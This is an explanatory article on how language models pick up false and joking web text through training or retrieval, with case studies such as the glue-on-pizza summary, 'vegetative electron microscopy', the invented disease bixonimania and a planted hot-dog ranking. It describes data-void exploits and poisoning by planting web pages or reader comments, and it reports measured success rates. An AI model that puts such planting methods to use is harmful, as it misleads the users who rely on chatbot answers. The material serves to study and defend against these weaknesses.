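# How language models absorb false and joking web text, and whether it can be removed without retraining

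## How a language model comes to state a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every word that could come next, picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers build them from enormous collections of writing, mostly from the web, which contains satire, sarcastic forum replies, hoaxes, propaganda and mistakes as well as reference works. The models repeat some of this material as fact when people ask sincere questions. Building a new model takes weeks of computing and often millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a false claim from a finished one. Whether a method can work depends on how the model came to state the claim.

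### Tokens, weights and the stages of training

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the basic step, predicting the next token, with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15, and so on through the vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The usual method for making them, described in the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

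A language model uses its weights to turn input tokens into output probabilities. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them, and they hold whatever the model retains from its training text. Another chapter of the same textbook, *Retrieval-Based Models*, places factual knowledge mainly in one type of component, the large feedforward layers. These layers don't store "the Louvre is in Paris" as a line of text. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) states that recall comes from many weights acting together and that no single weight encodes a fact.

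Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text well but does not behave like an assistant. To turn it into one, developers post-train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people preferred one over the other. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the sizes of these stages for a model family that the Allen Institute for AI released together with its training data. Pretraining used about 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material and then 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. Post-training used 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the pretraining figure, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*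 (2026).

Many chatbots also use retrieval. The system around the model turns the user's question into search queries, fetches web pages or other documents, and adds their text to the prompt with the question. The model then continues that longer text. Its weights do not change, as Jurafsky and Martin point out for anything that enters through a prompt. A fact in an answer can therefore come from the weights or from a retrieved page, and a reader often cannot tell which.

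### What the training objective measures

Pretraining lowers one number, the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ predictions it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the next token in the training text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01 (with natural logarithms). After each batch of text, the training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

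The formula has no term for whether the sentence is true, who wrote it, or whether the writer was joking. At each position, the answer counted as correct is the next word in the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that this kind of training has no way to enforce that the output is true.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose ten training pages give the year in which a certain bridge opened. Nine have 1931 and one has 1913, in otherwise identical wording, and each year is one token. If the model gives 1931 the probability $p$ and 1913 the rest, its average loss on that token is

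$$-0.9\log p-0.1\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest at $p=0.9$, where it equals 0.325. A model that put 0.99 on 1931 would do worse, at 0.470, because of the large penalty for the one page that disagrees. So the model that best matches its data assigns 0.9 to 1931 and 0.1 to the other year. If the nine pages had all copied a misprint and the bridge had really opened in 1913, the arithmetic would be the same, and the model would assign 0.9 to the misprint.

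The answer a user sees depends on how the system picks a token. If it always takes the most likely one, the answer is 1931 every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, one answer in ten is 1913. Most systems adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of 1913 falls from 10% to about 1%, and at 2 it rises to 25%. A model can therefore give a false claim a non-negligible probability but almost never state it, or state it once and not again when somebody tries to reproduce it.

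Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to expect real models to roughly match the frequencies in their training text. If scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained base model should therefore be calibrated, like a weather forecaster whose 70% forecasts of rain are right about 70% of the time. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Post-training can also make a model less likely to repeat popular falsehoods, and the paper lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors it reduces.

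How often a claim appears in the training text is only a baseline for the probability a model gives it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, so matching frequency alone would give the two equal probability. Some models favored the right solution and others did not, depending on their size and on how the errors were constructed. The number of times a claim appears in training can also differ from the number of web pages that make it, because developers remove duplicates, filter out pages they judge to be of low quality, and repeat some sources more than others.

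### The data void

If only one of the ten pages existed and it was a joke, the loss would be smallest when the model gave all the probability to the joke's answer. This is a limiting case, since in practice a single page among trillions of tokens may leave only a faint trace in the weights. But it shows why the amount of serious writing on a question matters as much as the amount of nonsense.

The term "data void" comes from Golebiewski and boyd's work on search engines. Their *Data Voids* (2018) defines it as a search term for which the relevant data is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Their example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, for which the first page of results was mostly text that weather and property services generate for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote a new page naming the town could easily reach the top of the results. For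 language models, the term applies to any question on which little serious text exists, so that a joke or a hoax may be the only answer available. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post explaining why its search summaries had passed on satirical advice to eat rocks, uses the term in this sense.

When a model searches the web, a single page in a data void can be enough to influence its answer. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) constructed 56 data voids across five topic areas, published one page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when they excluded pages on new domains that they had not submitted to search engines. Sceptical wording in the question helped only slightly. Of the answers that used or cited the planted content, 27% carried a warning.

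Those rates apply to voids, and most questions do not fall into one. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), chat assistants cited mostly highly credible sources. Low-credibility sources made up 0.7% of those cited by Perplexity, the most careful of the assistants.

### Kinds of false material

People who write false text on the web differ in whether they want readers to believe it. Satirists and sarcastic forum posters do not, and they rely on readers to notice the name of the site, the tone or the absurdity of the claim. These cues are easily lost or missed. The article about eating rocks had also appeared on the website of a geological software company, and a forum reply that recommends glue for keeping cheese on pizza is worded like ordinary cooking advice.

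Hoaxers and propagandists do try to make people believe them. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit set out to tie the town's name to the left-wing movement Antifa before reliable reports existed. Golebiewski and boyd describe how Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the rumour to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution. Propagandists also publish in bulk. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 sites that write nothing original and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

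Popular misconceptions are different because the people who write them down believe them. The same error can turn up independently on thousands of respectable pages. In the bridge example, this is the case where the nine are wrong.

Scanning and translation errors are unintentional. Olmo 3's training data includes academic PDFs that software converted into plain text. If the software misreads a digit, the model trains on the wrong digit just as it would on the right one. The same is true of a mistranslated sentence.

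The training loss doesn't depend on why someone wrote a false claim. Intent matters indirectly, because it affects how many copies of the claim exist and what text surrounds them. A propagandist publishes many copies and makes them look like news. A satirist usually publishes the claim once, among other jokes. Because a model predicts each token from the text before it, it can in principle learn to associate the claim with a joking context. That protection is lost when someone reposts the claim alone.

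### Three origins of a wrong answer

A wrong answer can come from the weights, from a retrieved page, or from no source whatever.

A language model may state a claim because its training text contained it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not classify this as hallucination, the usual term for a model's fluent falsehoods, even when the claim is false. Its example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers Tokyo, which is wrong but consistent with its training data. A joke that a model has learned as fact belongs in the same category. An error can also come from a document that the system has just retrieved, in which case the model's weights may hold nothing on the subject.

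The third is invention. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn, and presumably no web page supplied the other three. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a calibrated model must invent some facts of this kind, even when its training data contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so seeing one does not help predict another, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates and only one right one. The proportion of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many more are missing from it, and the model fills those gaps with plausible dates. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Removing jokes and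 lies from the data would not reduce these errors.

The weights and a retrieved page can also contradict each other. According to *PRISM* (2026), strong stored knowledge can override correct evidence in the supplied text, while models tend to follow misleading text where their stored knowledge is weak. Brink and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of three open models to tell which of the two sources an answer came from, and it scored up to 0.96 out of 1. This method requires access to the model's internals and doesn't show whether the source was right. It is much harder to tell from internal activity whether an answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models recall false associations by nearly the same internal process as true ones. Detectors that rely on that process scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on such errors in LLaMA models,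 where 0.5 is chance.

Users who can't inspect the model's internals can still run cruder checks. If an error disappears when the user turns off web search, it probably came from a web page. If the answer changes at every attempt, as the birthdays did, the model probably invented it. Rewording the question also helps. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become correct when the question is reworded without changing its meaning from those that recur under any phrasing. In the former case, the model already has the right fact and can produce it without any change to its weights.

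Which remedies can work depends on whether a false claim comes from the model's weights or from a page it retrieves. Correcting a claim stored in the weights requires changing the weights or adding a correction to the model's input each time the question comes up. Changing the weights does little about a bad page, because the next search can retrieve the page again. Google restricted satire and user-written content in its summaries after they contained errors. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting pages is not enough, because new malicious pages fill the gap unless somebody publishes good ones.

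A dispute over Russian propaganda shows why it matters whether a chatbot's false claims come from its training or from a search. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was "grooming" models by seeding the text they train on or search. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran 13 prompts through four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all 34 came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. If mass repetition had trained the claims into the models' weights, they should have appeared in answers to a wider range of prompts. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, the gaps left where reliable coverage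 is missing, and recommend better coverage of neglected subjects. Thirteen prompts on one day in April 2025 are too few to settle the question, but the pattern points to retrieval. If so, retraining the models would have been expensive and would not have fixed the problem.

When a model invents a fact, there is no stored error to delete. Bang and colleagues note that a model can avoid inventing facts by declining to answer when uncertain, which doesn't improve its knowledge, whereas correcting a stored error requires better information. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the persistence of invention to the tests developers use, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question, such as telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because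 a mistake loses nine points.

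## Documented cases and where each error came from

Among the best-known cases in which chatbots repeated nonsense from the web, there is firm evidence that the error came from training data in only one, which involved a meaningless scientific term. In the others, the first wrong answers most likely came from pages the chatbot had just fetched, though commentators have blamed training data for those too.

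### Glue on pizza and a daily rock

In May 2024 Google opened AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon began posting odd ones. One summary recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Another said that "eating the right rocks can be good for you" because they contain minerals. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, quotes both, along with a summary that recommended running with scissors as exercise.

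People quickly found the source texts. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the glue suggestion to a comment that the Reddit user Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier, which gave the same amount, one-eighth of a cup. The article about rocks that the geological software company had republished came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

The usual explanation is that the model was trained on Reddit. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its data, and when the companies announced the deal, people joked that Reddit posts would "poison" Google's AI. 404 Media presented the glue answer as proof that they had.

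Google, however, says that AI Overviews are "not simply generating an output based on training data". By its account, a customized language model works with the ordinary ranking system, and the summary is supposed to contain only information supported by the top web results. Google attributed most of the errors to misreading queries or nuances of language on web pages, and to a shortage of good pages. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the summary linked to one of the few sites that addressed the question.

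Google's account fits the evidence better. The rocks summary linked to its source. When the glue answer returned some weeks later, it cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. That article was too recent to have been in the training data. The payment to Reddit is consistent with either explanation, since a company can put licensed posts into a search index as easily as into a training set. The matching quantity shows that the answer came from the comment, but a model could have reproduced "1/8 cup" from its training data or copied it from a page.

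The phrase "not simply" does not rule out that the weights played some part, and the model may well have seen the glue comment in training. But whatever it had stored about glue, it summarized a joke on the page as if it were serious. Removing a stored claim about pizza would not fix that weakness in reading.

Outsiders can trace an error in AI Overviews only partway. They can find the source page and its date, follow the links in the summary, and use Google Trends to see whether anybody had asked the question before. They can't see which passages the system gave to the model or search the model's training data. They also can't find out what the model would have written without the passages, because AI Overviews has no version without search. It is also hard to confirm that the system gave a particular wrong answer. Google reported a very large number of faked screenshots, including some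 about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant, and it soon changed the system, so nobody can rerun the searches on the original version.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Vegetative electron microscopy does not exist, unlike scanning electron microscopy, a standard way of imaging surfaces with a beam of electrons. In November 2022 a Russian chemist using the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus pointed out the phrase on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then searched for it and found more papers, mostly by authors from Iran. Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn research, asked the publisher Elsevier about one of them. A spokesperson replied that the phrase was a way of conveying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by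 bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scanning error. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative cell wall" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and a program that reads straight across both columns joins them. Readers of Retraction Watch offered a second explanation. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative", *robeshi* and *royashi*, differ by a single dot, so a typing or translation error can turn scanning electron microscopy, a real technique, into the imaginary one.

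Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, accept both explanations. They found the column error in the digitized text of two papers from the 1950s, and they think the phrase appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 because of the Farsi dot. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so it cannot have put the phrase in those two Iranian papers.

The three researchers tested whether language models had picked up the phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-3.5's 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. The phrase persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is publicly known about the models' training data and concluded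 that the phrase most likely entered the models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The completion test is good evidence that GPT-3 had stored the phrase, because nothing fetches web pages during the test and whatever the model adds to the passage comes from its weights. The evidence that the phrase came from Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3 trained on far more of Common Crawl than the earlier models, but it also has over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more. BERT is also hard to compare with GPT-3 because it was trained to fill gaps in a sentence rather than continue one.

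Searching GPT-3's training text would settle the point, but OpenAI has not released it. Public collections are easier to examine. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an index that lets people search FineWeb, a large open collection of cleaned-up Common Crawl pages, for problematic content. According to the paper, Common Crawl provides over 80% of the training data for some modern models. A hit in such an index would show that the phrase was available to developers who used those pages, but not that a particular closed model had learned it there.

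A model that reproduces an error when completing a passage also may not state it as fact elsewhere. If it has memorized a badly scanned page, it may continue that page with "vegetative electron microscopy" and still recommend *scanning* electron microscopy to a student who asks how to photograph a pollen grain. Snoswell and colleagues tested only how models complete passages. Their test also doesn't show that chatbots wrote the later papers. Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase by April 2025, and it became more frequent in the 2020s. That increase could come from authors using language models, copying one another, or repeating the same mistake in translating from Farsi. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* appropriately describes the contamination of training data as "purported".

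Snoswell and colleagues' tests end with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which their developers have since replaced. Repeating the test on a 2026 model would be worthwhile, but the result would be harder to interpret because the phrase is now famous as a mistake, and a recent model has probably trained on articles that explain it. A tester would need to both have the model complete the old passage and ask it directly about the phrase, since it might produce the phrase in the passage but correctly answer that no such technique exists.

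### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how a false claim travels from the web into a language model. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she had Common Crawl in mind because most language models train on it. She invented an eye condition, a researcher and a university, and put a few mentions of them online. She thought there were too few blog posts to matter, and she was convinced that the models would not pick up her preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

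The condition, bixonimania, supposedly turns the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light. Her team published blog posts about it in March 2024. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 26 April under four invented names. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The results section includes the statement "this entire paper is made up", and the acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May and describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It reports the strongest effect in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

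Chatbots began describing the disease within weeks. The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) dates an answer from Microsoft's Copilot to 13 April 2024 and one from Perplexity to 27 April. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched.

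Given these dates, the first answers almost certainly did not come from training. Before a model trained on a new web page can answer users, a crawler has to collect the page, the developer has to filter the crawl and train on it, and the model has to go through post-training and release. That normally takes many months. Copilot gave its answer about four weeks after the first blog posts and 13 days before the first preprint was online. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 appears in the abstract of that preprint, which went online the day before Perplexity answered. The blog posts may have contained the same figure, but they were only weeks old, so Perplexity almost certainly found it by searching.

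Copilot may not have needed a source for its answer. Anyone who asks about bixonimania has already supplied the name and implied that it is a disease, and "relatively rare" is a safe guess about any unfamiliar disease. Models do sometimes go along with false premises. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked models questions about images without attaching any. Gemini 3 Pro identified the language of a non-existent newspaper as Spanish and cited mastheads such as "El País". A tester could also check whether a chatbot had drawn on the bixonimania pages by asking it about a second invented disease that had never appeared online. If Copilot described that one as rare and intriguing too, we could not tell from its original answer whether it had used the blog posts.

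Answers to questions about symptoms are more informative, because the user does not name the condition. Osmanovic Thunström found that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after she had rejected the common diagnoses and mentioned long hours at a screen. One would also expect this from a web search. Few pages connect pink eyelids with blue light, so a narrower description is more likely to turn up the invented ones.

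It is less clear why models accepted claims from papers full of jokes. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models. The models' safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones when the fabrications were written in familiar clinical language. The study put these claims in the prompt, where a search system also puts the text of a retrieved preprint. Most sentences in the bixonimania papers read like ordinary dermatology, and a search system that passes on only the abstract would omit the reference to the starship.

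Later answers are harder to attribute. Smithsonian magazine reports that ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania in 2025, by which time OpenAI could have trained new models on pages from the spring of 2024. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 real patients with dark circles under their eyes, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. The claim takes up one sentence of the paper's discussion, without the joking context from which a model could learn that the disease was fictional.

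The journal, Cureus, retracted the article in March 2026. On 10 April the preprint server withdrew the second fake paper, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Crawlers and search engines could therefore find that paper for two years. Osmanovic Thunström points out that chatbots use real-time information from the internet as well as their training. Her experiment shows that a few invented pages can reach people through a chatbot, but the early answers do not show that the pages had entered any model's weights. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports whether web search was on for the later answers.

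### The hot-dog article

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was following up a tip that people across the web were manipulating chatbots with articles on their own sites.

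Less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking when asked about hot-dog-eating tech journalists, but Anthropic's Claude was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account and introduces it with the remark that "all it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website". However, the ranking is very unlikely to have come from training data, since no developer retrains and releases its main chatbot within a day.

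Some chatbots' answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire" to it. For a while afterwards, the answers seemed to treat the article as more credible. This is even better evidence that the error came from the page, because editing a page would not change an error stored in a model's weights.

The article also had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on the topic. The same was presumably true of searches about eating rocks. That changed for the article once journalists covered the stunt. An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the same question and posted its answer in a comment. Grok described the article as deliberately fake and listed Schneier's post, then less than four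 hours old, among the coverage. If the comment is genuine, Grok found the correction the same way other chatbots had found the original article.

Germain's test doesn't show why Claude did better. Claude may have read more carefully, finding the page and discounting it, or it may never have seen the page because it didn't search or its search returned something else.

### Telling a stored error from a retrieved one

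The easiest test is to compare the date of the source text with the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the text is newer, the model cannot have learned it in training. If the text is older, the model could have either learned it in training or retrieved it from the web. The test therefore shows that the hot-dog article was retrieved, but it can't settle the source of the glue error, because the comment was already 11 years old when AI Overviews repeated it. The test also stops working for a given text once models have later cutoffs. No model available in April 2024 could have trained on the bixonimania preprints, but many current models could have.

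A model's training cutoff can be uncertain because developers sometimes add newer text in post-training or update a chatbot without changing its displayed name. A tester who doesn't trust the stated cutoff can use the release date of the exact model version instead, since its training data can't include pages published later.

Another test is to ask the same question with web search switched off. This is most reliable through a developer interface, where the tester controls the whole prompt. A consumer app may add results from an earlier search or saved notes about the user. Each attempt should start a new conversation, or the model may repeat its previous answer.

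One clean answer proves little. If the weights give a false answer a probability of 10%, like the minority date in the bridge example, and the tester asks $n$ times, the chance of never seeing the error is

$$0.9^n$$

With five attempts, the chance of never seeing the error is 59%, so the tester would more likely than not conclude that the weights don't contain it. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 attempts.

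A model that makes an error without searching the web may have learned it in training or made it up, and specific details help distinguish the two. If the model repeatedly gives the prevalence of bixonimania as one in 90,000, it has almost certainly learned the figure, but if it only calls the disease rare, it may be guessing. Asking the same question about an invented disease that has never been published gives a baseline for what the model says when it guesses.

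A completion test avoids random answers because the tester reads the model's probabilities directly. It works best on a base model, which has not yet been trained to refuse questions or add warnings. The tester supplies the start of a sentence, such as "We examined the fibres by", and compares the probability of "vegetative electron microscopy" with that of "scanning electron microscopy". If the nonsense phrase is more probable only in passages from the 1950s papers, the model has memorized those passages. If it is also more probable in new sentences about fibres or pollen, the model treats the phrase as the name of a technique, which would be much more likely to affect what users see.

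Outsiders cannot run this test properly on most commercial chatbots, because the companies do not release the base models. They can run it on open models. If the developer has also published the training data, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, they can search that data for the page where the model learned the phrase.

Someone who controls the source page can test further by changing one arbitrary detail, such as the number of hot dogs, and asking the chatbot again once search engines have indexed the new version. Germain did this more or less by accident. If the chatbot gives the new number, it is retrieving the page. If it still gives the old one, the error may come from the model's weights, but the tester first has to rule out an outdated copy in the search engine or a repost on another site.

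## How jokes and errors pass the filters on training data

If "vegetative electron microscopy" reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl, it passed the filters that OpenAI ran on the crawled pages. Companies rarely describe such filters in full, but three open collections have fully documented filters: Dolma 3 (the pretraining data of Olmo 3), DCLM (from a project comparing ways to select web text), and FineWeb. All three start from Common Crawl and discard most of it. None of the documented steps tests whether a page is true or whether its author was serious.

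### From a crawled page to clean text

The first step is text extraction, in which a program called Resiliparse turns a web page's HTML code into plain text, keeping the article and dropping the menus and other material around it. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on DCLM, reports that models trained on text extracted this way scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of 22 benchmark tasks than models trained on the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. But extraction can remove the clearest sign that an article is a joke, since a satirical site's name may appear only in the page header.

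For Dolma 3, the Allen Institute extracted text from 104 releases of Common Crawl, which run to the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues report how many documents remained after each later step.

| Step | What it measures | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and language identification | Web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases, language | 38.8 billion |
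| Removing exact copies | Whether two texts are identical | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | How much two texts overlap | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages | Strings of 500 bytes or more that recur | 9.7 billion |

The filtering rules remove pages that contain little prose, such as lists of links and pages full of symbols. The address blocklist excludes spam and adult sites. An Onion article is written in ordinary English and is of ordinary length, so it should pass as easily as a news report.

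Academic PDFs, which make up 13.6% of the final Dolma 3 mix, are processed separately. In one step, a language model, Gemma 3, checks the first page of every document, but only for personal information such as government ID numbers. This step would not remove a paper for having an invented author or describing an invented disease.

Removing copies weakens propagandists who post the same text on many sites, because only one copy survives, but it does not remove a popular misconception that thousands of people have each written in their own words. From each group of near-copies, the Dolma 3 pipeline keeps the one the crawler fetched most recently. If the crawler fetched the geological company's copy of the article about eating rocks after it fetched The Onion's, the pipeline keeps the company's copy.

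Deduplication also erases the majority in the bridge example, in which nine pages give 1931, one gives 1913 and the wording is otherwise the same. Removing exact copies leaves one page for each year. Those two pages differ by a single number, so the next step would almost certainly treat them as near-copies and keep the more recent capture. The year that the model learns would then depend on when the pages were crawled. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge part of this loss, describing the number of copies as a weak sign of quality that their method discards.

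### What a quality score measures

Quality filters run after the rules and, despite their name, don't necessarily catch nonsense. DCLM compared several kinds and found that the best was a fastText classifier, a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier was trained on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages, and was used to keep the top-scoring 10% of the collection.

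The good examples were machine-written answers to instructions, from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset, and high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that a page's score reflects how closely it resembles that material. The Allen Institute used the same two sources for Dolma 3 and added two collections of chatbot conversations.

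*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise a page's DCLM score the most. They include "Why", "Answer:", "Additionally", "ELI5" (short for the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five") and "Edit:", which Reddit users write before an addition to a post. These words mark a page as an explanation or a forum answer, and a joke reply recommending glue on pizza has the same form as a serious reply.

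The Reddit answers in the classifier's training set were chosen for their votes, and people vote for jokes too. Developers were using Reddit votes as a measure of quality before DCLM. According to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3.

The filter used to make FineWeb-Edu from the larger FineWeb dataset comes closer to judging content. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A small classifier learned to imitate those ratings, and filtering with it cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The large model read whole passages but rated only how educational they were, so a clear account of a disease that does not exist could score well.

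Truth does influence filtering indirectly, because developers choose among filters by training models on the filtered text and testing them on benchmarks. Some benchmarks measure factual knowledge, such as MMLU, which consists of exam questions from school and professional subjects. If a filter let through a lot of bad chemistry, the model trained on that text would presumably score lower on MMLU. But this influence is weak and applies only to subjects that appear in exams. In the DCLM experiments, the model scored 35.7 on the 22 tasks when the classifier used Wikipedia pages as its good examples, and 41.0 when it used instructions and Reddit answers. The researchers also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in choosing training data.

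In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested whether a quality filter can tell reliable news from unreliable news. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate highly and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples that large, the test would have detected a gap in pass rates of much more than two percentage points at any cutoff. The DCLM and Dolma 3 classifiers use different examples of good text, but they also score text by its resemblance to them, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

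A high quality score can also make a model train on a false statement more often than if the same statement were on an average page. The Allen Institute divided its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, then repeated the highest-scoring pages. In one curve that Ettinger and colleagues show, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

### Reader comments

The filters assess each page as a whole, but many pages have more than one author. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often readers' comments end up in training data. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in stored copies of those pages with test text, then ran the copies through the steps used for Dolma 3.

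Extraction kept 71.9% of the test comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Multiplying the last three figures gives 5.5%. The overall estimate is then

$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

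The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of a collection that has already gone through most of the filtering. The filters also remove most other pages, so pages with surviving comments make up more than 0.13% of what is left. Counting words instead of pages would make the comments a smaller amount of text relative to Wikipedia, since the test comments averaged 37.5 words and the average Wikipedia document in Dolma 3 is about 550 tokens long. Most people who comment on web pages are neither joking nor lying, so the estimate shows how much room there is for false comments, not how many there are.

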